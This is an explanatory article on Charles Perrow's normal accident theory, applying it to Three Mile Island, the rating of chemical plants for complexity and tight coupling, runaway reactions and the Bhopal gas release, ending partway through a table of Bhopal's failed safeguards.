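# Normal accident theory applied to chemical plants and frontier AI

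## What normal accident theory claims

Normal accident theory is a sociological theory of accidents in hazardous technologies such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). Perrow argued that in some systems the way the parts connect leads to serious accidents, which he called normal accidents or system accidents. In his view, better equipment, training and management can make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

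In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow recalls that when the book appeared, the prevailing view traced accidents to a single failure or an operator's mistake, and the usual remedy was more training or more backup equipment. Three Mile Island persuaded him that this view missed something.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

In a reactor of this type, water in a closed primary loop carries heat from the radioactive core to the steam generators. There the heat boils water in a separate secondary loop, and the steam drives a turbine. The pressurizer, a tank on the primary loop, holds water with a cushion of steam above it and keeps the loop at the right pressure.

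At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The probable trigger was perhaps a cup of water, which had leaked through seals in the equipment that purifies the secondary water and set off a false control signal. *Normal Accidents* describes four failures in the first thirteen seconds:

1. The secondary pumps stopped, so the secondary loop no longer drew heat out of the primary loop.
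2. Emergency pumps started up, but closed valves blocked their lines. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed the problem, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.
3. As pressure in the primary loop rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, which was its purpose. It should have closed again when the pressure dropped. It stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.
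4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The reactor shut itself down within seconds, which ended the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat long after a shutdown, so the core still needed water.

Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow argues that the crew would have easily handled any one of them if it had occurred alone. The relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once before in this unit. The misleading light had been added in response to that earlier failure in the unit, because operators had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open.

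The crew's next steps made matters much worse. They had no instrument for the water level in the core. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so such an instrument had seemed unnecessary. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer instead. As pressure fell, water in the core turned to steam and pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. Its gauge correctly showed a high and rising level, and the crew concluded that the system held too much water. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure and damage the pipes. When the emergency system began pumping in 1,000 gallons a minute, they cut the flow to less than 100.

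Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and more than half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

The President's Commission that investigated the accident in 1979 named the operators' actions as the major cause. It found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had not cut the emergency water flow. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) replied that cutting the flow became an error only in hindsight. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing in 1977, but avoided the same outcome because their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and they soon found the faulty valve. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built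 both reactors, shared the operators' fear of overfilling. After the accident, the company told operators to keep the water flowing. That instruction proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the experts moved back toward the earlier one.

It is hard to call the accident unforeseeable, though, when engineers in two organizations had foreseen it. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had described almost exactly this sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had spent months trying to get a warning sent to every plant with this equipment. Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only afterwards, because power companies sent the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and no operator could have remembered them all or known in the moment which one applied. On that reading, an accident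 can be unforeseeable even if someone had described it in advance, provided that designers and crews could not realistically have used the information in time. This position is easier to defend, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever classifies the accident.

### The argument

Put as a series of steps, the theory runs as follows.

1. Every part of a system can fail. Perrow counts as parts the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment.
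2. In some systems, separate failures can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see or understand. Perrow's term for this property is interactive complexity.
3. If such a system also lacks slack, a disturbance spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. This is tight coupling.
4. Safeguards, meaning the devices, procedures and checks that keep a failure from becoming an accident, are themselves parts. They can fail too, and each one adds new possible interactions.
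5. Some accidents are therefore built into any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

Few engineers would dispute that parts fail, but the claim about safeguards is more contentious. The argument needs that claim because the natural response to the first three steps is to add another layer of protection. Perrow relies on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced the simultaneous failure of supposedly independent components to the complexity of the designs, and noted that engineers often add that complexity to prevent such failures. Perrow also cites the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

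Cases like this show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. The conclusion requires only that added protection never brings the risk to zero. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that there are also ways to make a plant safer without adding backups.

Perrow has another reason to doubt that good management can solve the problem. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. Interactive complexity requires decentralized control, because the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to do both.

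### The terms

Perrow divides a system into four levels: parts (a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the secondary cooling system) and the whole system (the power plant). An **incident** is damage confined to a part or a unit, even if the plant has to stop. An **accident** is damage to a subsystem or the whole system. By this definition, most mishaps are incidents. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports each year. Perrow estimated that about 10 percent of these concerned accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. The public would have heard about almost none of them.

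Accidents come in two kinds. In a **component failure accident**, one or more parts fail in a sequence that designers expected. In a **system accident**, several failures interact in a way that designers did not foresee and operators could not understand in time. Both kinds begin with the failure of a part, often a trivial one, so the size of the initial failure does not indicate the kind of accident.

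Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, adds the condition that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. Three Mile Island fits this condition poorly. Perrow concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he claims that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had.

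**Interactive complexity** is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Its opposite is linearity, where effects follow an expected sequence or are at least easy to see. In one of Perrow's examples, an oil tanker scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engines interacted because they were close together, not because anyone had designed a connection between them.

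Complexity in this sense has little to do with how sophisticated a technology is. Perrow classes building fighter aircraft as linear, although the work is intricate. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, but in systems prone to system accidents the share is perhaps 90 percent instead of 99 percent.

**Tight coupling** is a lack of slack, so a change in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time or room to recover. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply. Other manufacturers' designs would have given operators 15 or even 30 minutes. The Three Mile Island design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, so this kind of coupling is partly a design choice.

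**Catastrophic potential** is the ability of a system to harm very many people in one accident, however unlikely. Perrow had in mind hundreds of deaths at once, or damage to the lives of thousands or millions. He ranked nuclear power and nuclear weapons highest. *Normal Accidents* places chemical plants somewhat lower, with likely deaths normally in the hundreds. Catastrophic potential is independent of complexity and coupling, so a system prone to system accidents may hurt hardly anyone, while a simple system can kill thousands when it fails.

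### The chart

Perrow placed about two dozen systems on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex on one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other. One or two examples from each quadrant show how the chart works.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, chemical plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

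When a dam fails, the cause is usually easy to understand: a component gave way. But the failure cannot be isolated, and it brings down the rest. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Universities are full of unplanned interactions, and even value them, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A chemical plant is less simple than a dam and leaves less time to respond than a university. It may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but links two stages that would otherwise have little to do with each other, and the operators cannot pause its reactions while they think.

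Perrow placed systems on the chart by his own judgement, and he does not regard their positions as permanent. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate lanes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. The chart classifies systems rather than accidents. The Fermi reactor belonged in the same quarter as Three Mile Island, but Perrow treats Fermi's partial meltdown as a component failure accident. He considers component failure accidents far more common than system accidents, even in complex, tightly coupled plants.

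### What "normal" means

Perrow uses "normal" to describe a property of the system, not how often accidents occur. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. System accidents are uncommon, and catastrophic ones are rarer still because they also require bad luck in factors such as the wind, the time of day and the number of people nearby.

Perrow's forecasts rested on more than the theory. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and, extrapolating from that record, expected about sixteen more within five years. In 1984 he anticipated a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl fulfilled that forecast in 1986, but it lends the theory little support because Perrow later attributed it to management failures and denied that it was a normal accident.

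The claim that a chemical plant, or a company training a very large AI model, is bound to have a normal accident raises four questions. The first is whether the system is complex and tightly coupled, judged on evidence other than its past accidents. The second is whether a past disaster offered as proof was a system accident. Perrow himself says that Bhopal, the 1984 gas release in India that killed thousands, was not. The third is whether systems in the complex, tightly coupled quarter of the chart have more accidents than others, or whether systems are only labelled that way after something has gone wrong. The fourth is what owners and regulators should do if the description fits. If a system's catastrophic potential is extensive enough, Perrow would have society abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

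## How to judge whether a chemical plant is complex and tightly coupled

Perrow published no formula for placing a system on his chart. He did publish two lists of features, one for complexity and one for coupling, and an assessor can use them to rate a particular plant in five steps:

1. Draw the system's boundary.
2. Name the loss to avoid.
3. Look for each feature of interactive complexity.
4. Look for each feature of tight coupling.
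5. Place the plant on the chart.

### The boundary and the loss

The boundary an assessor draws around the system determines which failures count as internal. Suppose several reactors on one site share a cooling-water system. If the boundary surrounds a single reactor, a loss of cooling water is an outside disturbance and the reactor looks fairly simple. When the boundary surrounds the whole site, the cooling system is internal, and the assessor can see that it connects all the reactors.

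The choice of system boundary also affects whether damage counts as an accident or only an incident. A burst vessel may destroy a small plant but be only an incident in one unit of a large site. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, notes that analysts can define a system and its levels in various ways, and that their choice significantly affects the result. For most chemical plants, a sensible boundary includes the process equipment, the utilities that serve it, the safeguards, and the people who run and maintain them.

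Which loss is being judged matters because a plant can be complex in one respect and simple in another. For example, impurities might get into the product in dozens of obscure ways, while toxic gas could escape from only one tank. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow sorts potential victims into four groups, listed in Ohio University's *Book Review*: people who work at the plant, others who take part in its business (such as a delivery driver), bystanders, and future generations. Chemical plants usually need only a few operators, so the risk of a catastrophe falls mainly on people outside the plant. In the same book, he attributes that risk largely to exploding vapor clouds and releases of toxic substances such as chlorine gas.

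### Features of complexity

Perrow's list pairs each feature of a complex system with its linear opposite. The examples here are typical of chemical plants.

| Complex | Linear | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Equipment spread out | A pump fire burns the cables of the unit next door |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One cooling-water system serves several reactors |
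| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Heat from one stage warms another |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Only one specialist on the shift understands the control system |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A reactor's hot output warms its own feed |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls | Cutting a furnace's fuel also reduces the steam it raises |
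| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators infer a liquid level from a gauge that covers part of the tank |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Nobody knows at what temperature a residue decomposes |

Reusing heat can create several of these features at once. A plant may cool a hot stream by passing it through a heat exchanger, where it warms a cold stream on its way to another stage. If the exchanger clogs, the stage that needs cooling runs too hot and the stage that needs heating runs too cold, so operators see two intermingled sets of symptoms with one cause. If the exchanger uses a reactor's output to warm that reactor's feed, it also creates a feedback loop, because a hotter reactor receives hotter feed, which heats it further.

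Shared utilities are harder to spot because a drawing of the main process may leave them out. Steam, electricity, cooling water and the compressed air that moves many control valves often come from central systems. When the air pressure drops, valves across the site move to their default positions at about the same time. A shared utility is most dangerous when it also supplies the safeguards. If one power cut stops the emergency cooling pump and silences the temperature alarm, the plant has a common-cause failure, the loss of several safeguards at once through a single cause. An assessor therefore has to trace what each safeguard depends on.

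Devices that separate subsystems deserve the same attention. Perrow's example is a check valve, which lets liquid flow from one tank to another but not back. The valve may stay open for years, and when the pressure reverses, debris, corrosion or a weakened spring may keep it from closing.

Indirect information played a part in the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Operators were filling a distillation tower, a tall column that separates liquids by boiling point. According to *Sources of technology failure* (2023), the instrument measured the liquid level only up to ten feet, the maximum the tower was supposed to hold. An alarm covered higher levels, but crews routinely ignored it. The liquid rose past 80 feet to the top of the tower, overflowed and caught fire. An assessor could have found this weakness in advance by asking what each instrument measures and over what range.

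Limited understanding of the process needs more care to judge. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005) describes an explosion in a distillation column whose contents could decompose at high temperature. Information about this hazard existed but never reached the operators. Their instructions did not mention it, and the column had no interlock to shut off the heat automatically. Operators find such a plant as baffling as one that nobody understands. But the remedy is to pass on the information, so the case is poor evidence that the technology itself is beyond understanding.

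### Features of coupling

| Tight | Loose | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No delays possible | Processing can wait | A reaction keeps producing heat after operators stop the feed |
| Fixed sequences | Order can change | The crew must clear a furnace of gas before lighting it |
| Only one method | Alternatives available | Only one reactor can make the product |
| Little slack | Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | The tank between two stages holds ten minutes' supply |
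| Only designed-in buffers | Improvised buffers available | Relief valves and emergency cooling are the only protection |
| Only designed-in substitutions | Improvised substitutions available | A spare pump helps only if engineers have already connected it |

The entry on buffers is the most open to dispute. Shaba, a safety consultant, agrees that chemical plants are complex but argues that they are less tightly coupled than Perrow thought because engineers design buffers into them. By Perrow's criteria, however, relying on designed-in buffers is a sign of tight coupling. Such buffers help only with the kinds of trouble their designers anticipated, while a loosely coupled system leaves people room to improvise.

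Both are partly right. A relief valve sized for one kind of overpressure may be useless against another. But a tank with six hours' supply gives the next stage six hours, whatever stopped the flow, and it would be odd to treat that as evidence of tight coupling. A more useful test is how long the crew has to prevent the loss after the first sign of trouble. Chemical engineers can estimate that time for one common hazard.

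### Runaway reactions

An exothermic reaction gives off heat that the operators have to remove. The rate of a typical reaction rises roughly exponentially with temperature, but cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant.

A reaction might produce five times as much heat at 120 °C as at 100 °C. If the coolant is at 20 °C, the same rise increases the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant from 80 to 100 degrees, so cooling increases by only a quarter. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant removes it, the mixture warms, the reaction speeds up and the gap widens. This process, called thermal runaway, is an example of tight coupling because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting whether or not anyone has understood the problem.

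Large reactors are more vulnerable because they produce heat throughout their volume but lose it mostly through their walls, and volume grows faster than wall area. *Determination of TD24 by ARC Instruments for Thermal Risk Assessment*, a guide from the laboratory instrument maker NETZSCH, describes conditions inside them as close to adiabatic, meaning that almost no heat escapes.

The usual worst case is a cooling failure. The intended reaction continues and heats the mixture until the reactants run out. NETZSCH's *Thermal risk assessment in chemical processes* calls the temperature at that point the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction. A high enough temperature can set off a second reaction, often the decomposition of the mixture, which may end in an explosion.

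Engineers can't directly measure the probability of a runaway reaction, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability* points out, so they use the time available as a substitute. The **time to maximum rate under adiabatic conditions** is how long a reaction takes to reach its fastest rate from a given starting temperature, assuming that no heat escapes. Francis Stoessel, a Swiss specialist in process safety, rates the probability of a runaway as low if this time is more than 24 hours, medium if it is between 8 and 24 hours, and high if it is less than 8 hours, which is about one working shift. NETZSCH (2023) summarizes the scheme, which rates severity separately, by how far the temperature would rise. Perrow similarly distinguishes coupling from catastrophic potential.

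A standard approximation for the time is:

time = (c × R × T²) / (q × E)

Here c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the mixture by one degree, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and T is the starting temperature in kelvins. q is the heat output per kilogram at that temperature, and E is the activation energy, which indicates how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature.

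Consider an invented reactor that runs at 80 °C. Warming a kilogram of its contents by one degree takes 2,000 joules. When the cooling fails, the vessel still contains enough unreacted material to release 80,000 joules per kilogram, which heats the mixture by 40 degrees, to 120 °C. At that temperature the mixture decomposes and gives off 1 watt per kilogram, with an activation energy of 100,000 joules per mole. Since 120 °C is 393 kelvins, the calculation is:

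(2,000 × 8.314 × 393²) / (1 × 100,000) ≈ 25,700 seconds, or about 7 hours

That puts the reactor in Stoessel's high-probability band. If the operators add one ingredient more slowly, so that only half as much unreacted material is present at any moment, the mixture reaches 100 °C instead of 120 °C after a cooling failure. At that temperature, its heat output is about 0.19 watts per kilogram and the time to maximum rate is about 33 hours. This change in procedure moves the reactor into the low-probability band with the same equipment and chemistry.

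The crew cannot count on all of those hours, even though the formula tends to underestimate them by assuming that the decomposing material does not run out. Masaryk University's *Thermal Safety* (2020) describes a "time of no return", after which restoring cooling can no longer stop the runaway. The crew also has to notice the problem, and in the first version of the example, the temperature initially rises from 120 °C by less than two degrees an hour. *Thermal risk in batch reactors* includes failure to detect a runaway in time among the conditions for one.

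Some reactions in chemical plants leave more than a day to respond. Others fit the description in the extracts from *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, which call reactions in these plants almost instantaneous and impossible to delay. The time to maximum rate measures only how quickly a runaway reaction develops in one vessel. A pipe can still burst without warning in a plant whose reactor leaves plenty of time to respond.

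### The accidents Perrow offers as evidence

The petrochemical industry is an important test for Perrow because he considered it large, mature and for the most part well run, with strong financial reasons to avoid accidents. If it has system accidents anyway, inexperience and carelessness are less convincing explanations. Companies refused him plant tours and told him they did not want their problems made public. He relied heavily on European firms and on engineers who published accounts of their own failures, so his cases cannot show how common system accidents are.

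One of those accounts describes an ammonia plant whose reformer, a furnace in which natural gas reacts with steam to make hydrogen, failed badly during a start-up. Operators had to reduce the pressure of the fuel gas, and they judged how far to reduce it by the temperature of the process gas leaving the reformer. The engineers learned afterwards that this temperature could be misleading. When there was too little air, surplus fuel passed unburned into a later section of the furnace, where exhaust gas heats other streams, so reducing the surplus did not change the temperature the operators were watching.

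Other problems affected the same flow of heat. The louvers, adjustable slats that control the draft, had stuck. The fan speed was a design problem, a sulfur-removal step added heat, and an auxiliary boiler had an unexpected effect. Perrow doubted that instruments could have tracked all this, and thought there was little anyone could do to monitor the louvers.

The case involved indirect information, interacting controls, limited understanding and subsystems joined by heat, all of which are on his list. It is weaker evidence that the accident was inevitable. The plant engineer who wrote the account thought the accident would not have happened if the staff had known beforehand what they knew afterwards. But the engineer worried that this knowledge would fade as people left, and argued that a system needing "superhuman operators" should be modified. Another engineer replied that crews struggled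 to control older plants too, which suggests experience had not solved the problem.

Perrow's other main example is the 1969 explosion at Union Carbide's plant in Texas City, which Ohio University describes as a system accident with no deaths or serious injuries. The plant purified butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. During a compressor repair, operators kept a distillation column running in a closed circuit, with all the condensed vapor flowing back into it. Investigators concluded that butadiene had slowly leaked through a supposedly closed valve. Vinylacetylene, an unstable by-product, became more concentrated in the remaining liquid. The liquid level at the bottom of the column also fell and exposed heating tubes, which became hot enough to set off the vinylacetylene.

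This accident comes closer to the definition of a system accident than most do. The leak, the closed circuit and the falling level were each fairly ordinary, but together they changed the composition of the liquid where the crew could not see it and supplied the heat to ignite it. Whether designers could reasonably have foreseen this is still a matter of judgement, since they could have tested vinylacetylene for instability.

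Shaba says that Perrow found similar interactions in the Texas City explosion of 1947. That disaster began with fertilizer aboard a ship in the harbor, so it provides little evidence about whether chemical plants are complex.

### Flixborough

The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, is much better known than either of Perrow's main examples. The plant made an ingredient of nylon by partly oxidizing cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. After one of a series of reactors cracked, the company bypassed it with a temporary pipe. About eight weeks later the pipe failed, and an estimated 30 tons of cyclohexane vapor escaped and exploded. The blast happened on a Saturday, when few workers were on site, and killed 28 people, including all 18 in the control room. AIChE's *Flixborough Case History* reports damage to more than 1,800 houses in the area.

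Perrow uses Flixborough as an example of production pressure, the push to keep a plant running and restart it quickly after an interruption. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that the quintessential system accident occurs without such pressure, so Flixborough does not qualify.

The technical findings also point to a component failure accident. The official inquiry calculated that the bypass could withstand normal operation, but that its bellows, or flexible joints, would probably fail at a pressure of 10.3 to 10.4 bar. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the relief valve was set to open at 11.0 bar, so it could not protect the new pipe. An engineer could have found this mismatch with a calculation before the plant restarted, which suggests that it was not a complex interaction, even though the modification had defeated a safeguard. The plant had many of the features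 on Perrow's lists, but a much simpler failure destroyed it.

### How ratings go wrong

An assessor should rate each plant separately, not the industry as a whole. Perrow's chart has a single point for chemical plants, although they range from a small batch reactor to a site with dozens of connected units. Even plants that make the same products differ. *Sources of technology failure* quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins on a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest. Their complexity had built up as owners modified them. An assessor therefore needs up-to-date drawings of the plant, including temporary pipes.

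A plant's rating can depend on where the assessor draws its boundary. An owner who wants a reassuring rating can leave out the power supply and the maintenance contractors, while a critic can include so many outside organizations that nearly any business looks complex. It helps to fix the boundary before rating the features, then repeat the rating with a wider one. If the plant changes quadrant, the assessor should report both results.

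Ratings based only on normal operation can also mislead. The ammonia plant and BP's distillation tower both failed during start-up. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives an offshore example. Before a blow-out at the Snorre A oil platform, the people planning work on one of its wells did not consider the job particularly complex. Once the crew lost control of the well, they could not see what was happening below and had to infer it from vague symptoms. Connections that had hardly mattered the day before also blocked the recovery. The crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but an approaching supply ship might have ignited the gas. They needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but had shut it down to avoid sparks.

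SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling may change during a crisis. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because almost any plant looks complex after an accident. Raters who know a plant's accident history may base their ratings of its complexity and coupling on that history, which is one reason critics call the chart circular.

Shaba expects different assessors to reach different results, and Perrow provides no weights for combining the features, so even careful raters may disagree. Two people can at least rate the plant separately, without seeing its accident record, and write down the evidence for each feature. They can easily settle a disagreement over whether two pumps share a power supply, but not one over whether the plant is "complex".

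### A storage depot and an integrated plant

A large hazard does not by itself make a site complex, though people confuse the two. A fuel depot may hold far more flammable liquid than a chemical plant, but it is only meant to store the liquid. The tanks stand apart, and each has a simple job. Operators can measure the levels directly, stop a delivery or send it to another tank. In normal operation, such a depot belongs on the linear, loosely coupled side of the chart.

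Even a simple storage depot can have a terrible accident. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Learning lessons from major incidents* includes the storage sites at San Juan Ixhuatepec in Mexico and Buncefield in England. Fires and explosions at San Juan Ixhuatepec killed about 500 people in 1984. At Buncefield in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with gasoline, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The tank overflowed and the vapor exploded. Two safeguards failed, but designers expect a tank to overflow when nothing stops the filling. Once a vapor cloud has formed, however, the crew has very little time to act, so the depot becomes more tightly coupled, like a dam that has started to give way.

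An integrated chemical plant may rate as more complex than a plant that holds more material, because its reactors share steam and cooling water, one stage heats another, and operators infer much of what is happening from instruments. Its coupling depends partly on the size of the tanks between stages and how quickly a runaway reaction in each reactor would reach its maximum rate. Two integrated plants could therefore both fall in the complex half of the chart, with one near the top because it is tightly coupled and the other well below it.

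Storage is not always simple either. Methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, can undergo a runaway reaction if water gets into its tank, so an assessor who rated the tank like one holding gasoline would miss this hazard.

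## How to tell whether Bhopal was a system accident

On the night of December 2–3, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas over surrounding neighborhoods. Estimates of the toll vary widely. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) cites the Indian government's figures of 15,248 people killed and 554,895 injured.

Bhopal was a system accident if several failures interacted in a way that the plant's designers could not have foreseen and the people present could not have understood in time.

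### The tank

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It made an insecticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at 39 °C, gives off a highly toxic vapor twice as heavy as air, and reacts violently with water. The plant stored MIC in two underground steel tanks, 610 and 611, and kept a third, 619, as a spare. Each tank could hold about 60 tonnes.

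*Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) sets out the company's storage rules. (Rohatgi ran a government research laboratory in the city at the time of the accident.) Staff had to keep the MIC near 0 °C and under nitrogen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. They also had to keep the tanks no more than half full or have a spare tank available.

Two pipes could carry gas away from each tank. In normal operation, nitrogen and vapor left through the process vent header. If the pressure passed 40 psi (pressures here are in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), a thin metal disc burst, a safety valve opened, and the gas left through the relief valve vent header. The gas then went to a scrubber, a tower in which caustic soda neutralizes MIC, and to a flare that could burn it.

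### The night of December 2–3

MIC production had ended six weeks earlier, and the company planned to close the plant. Tank 610 still held about 41 tonnes, or 70 percent of its capacity. Managers had turned off the refrigeration, so the liquid was at roughly 15 to 20 °C. On November 30 and December 1, operators tried to push MIC out of the tank with nitrogen, but the pressure did not rise. The metal disc was intact, so the nitrogen was probably escaping through a valve that should have been shut.

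The pressures in this timetable come from Union Carbide's own investigation, which Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarizes. Most of the details about the workers come from Ayres and Rohatgi.

| Time | Pressure in tank 610 | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 10:30 p.m. | | A worker is told to wash out pipes in the MIC unit, and the water starts running |
| 10:20 p.m. | 2 psi | Last known reading before the shift changes at 10:45 |
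| 11:00 p.m. | 10 psi | The new shift sees the reading and does not act on it |
| 11:30 to 11:45 p.m. | | Workers' eyes sting and they find a leak; the supervisor decides to deal with it after the tea break |
| 12:15 a.m. | About 30 psi, then off the scale at 55 | The tank rumbles and gives off heat; the safety valve screeches |
| 12:45 a.m. | | The supervisor turns off the washing water |
| 12:50 to 1:00 a.m. | | An operator sounds the toxic gas siren |
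| 1:30 to 2:30 a.m. | Below 40 psi | The safety valve closes again |

Ayres and Rohatgi put the rise toward 40 psi at 12:40 a.m., not 12:15. The crew had either 75 or 100 minutes between the 11 p.m. reading and this rise, depending on which account is right. About 28 to 30 tonnes of toxic chemicals escaped over roughly two hours.

### Water, chloroform and iron

Union Carbide's investigators analyzed the residue in the tank and reproduced its main components in the laboratory. They concluded that 450 to 900 kilograms of water had mixed with the MIC, along with 700 to 1,400 kilograms of chloroform. The plant used chloroform as a solvent and normally distilled nearly all of it out of the MIC. In October, staff ran the distillation column too hot, and the last MIC it produced contained 12 to 16 percent chloroform, against a limit of 0.5 percent. Staff sent this MIC to tank 610 instead of the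 tank for substandard product.

The water reacted with the MIC first, producing heat and carbon dioxide. Ayres and Rohatgi's figures imply that each kilogram of water released about 8.6 million joules. If warming a kilogram of the liquid by one degree takes 2,000 joules, 500 kilograms of water would have been enough to warm the whole tank by about 50 degrees.

The company's investigators believed that this heat broke down the chloroform, releasing chloride that corroded the steel tank. Iron from the steel then catalyzed another heat-producing reaction, in which MIC molecules join in groups of three to form a solid called trimer. The liquid must eventually have passed 200 °C, and the investigators calculated an average pressure of 180 psi during the release, more than four times the pressure the tank was built for.

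The metals in the residue matched the steel of the tank, but according to a 2024 article in Loss Prevention Bulletin, iron most likely also entered with the water, from rusty vent pipes. If so, one leak supplied both the water and the iron catalyst.

### How the water got in

Union Carbide and the Indian government agreed that water caused the reaction but disagreed about how it reached the tank. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) compares four explanations.

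The government's investigators, from the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), concluded that the water came from workers washing pipes. The workers had not inserted a slip blind, a metal plate that seals off the pipe being washed. According to the investigators, the water rose seven meters and traveled about 150 meters through the vent pipes to the tank. Critics reply that the water pressure was too low and that closed valves blocked its path. Investigators who drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point two months after the accident found no water. Macleod answers that nobody knows which valves were open, and that the hot gas could have cleared the water from the pipe.

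The consulting firm Arthur D. Little, working for Union Carbide, concluded that a disgruntled worker had committed sabotage by connecting a hose directly to the tank. Its evidence included a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. Macleod calls this evidence circumstantial and says that everyone on shift contested the account. A press release issued with the CSIR report called the sabotage claim "obviously an afterthought", according to a news story republished by Sikh Heritage Education. JPT's *Bhopal*, written by a former Union Carbide employee, says sabotage is likely because calculations of the pressure lost along the pipes appear to rule out water from pipe washing having reached the tank.

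The tank had no proper nitrogen pressure for six weeks, so water or caustic soda from the scrubber could have seeped in gradually. The laboratory tests reproduced the residue by adding all the water at once, but that does not prove the water entered the tank that way.

Someone trying to restore the nitrogen pressure may have attached a water hose by mistake. The water and nitrogen lines had different colors and nozzles, but Macleod points out that many drivers put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions.

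Whether Bhopal counts as a system accident depends partly on how water entered the tank. If it came from pipe washing, several failures had to combine: a missing slip blind, leaking valves and an unusual connection between pipes. If someone connected a hose by mistake, a single error was enough. Sabotage would put the water's entry outside the theory's scope, because it is not an accidental failure. But it would not explain why the tank was warm and overfull, or why there was so little to protect the city from a leak.

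### The safeguards

Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Learning from Bhopal*, by the engineers Kenneth Bloch and Briana Jung, describes the alarm and gauges. Most of the other entries here come from Ayres and Rohatgi.

| Safeguard | Design limit | State that night | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keeps the MIC near 0 °C | Off, with the refrigerant removed | Already out of service |
| Temperature alarm | Sounds above 11 °C | Disconnected, because the uncooled tank was always warmer than that | Defeated by an interaction |
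| Scrubber | About 8 tonnes of MIC an hour; 15 psi | On standby; staff tried to start it, but the meter showed no flow | Out of service and too small |
| Flare | Small releases only | Disconnected, with a length of pipe missing | Out of service and too small |
| Water curtain | Reaches 12 to 15 meters | Available, but the gas came out at about 30 meters | Too small |
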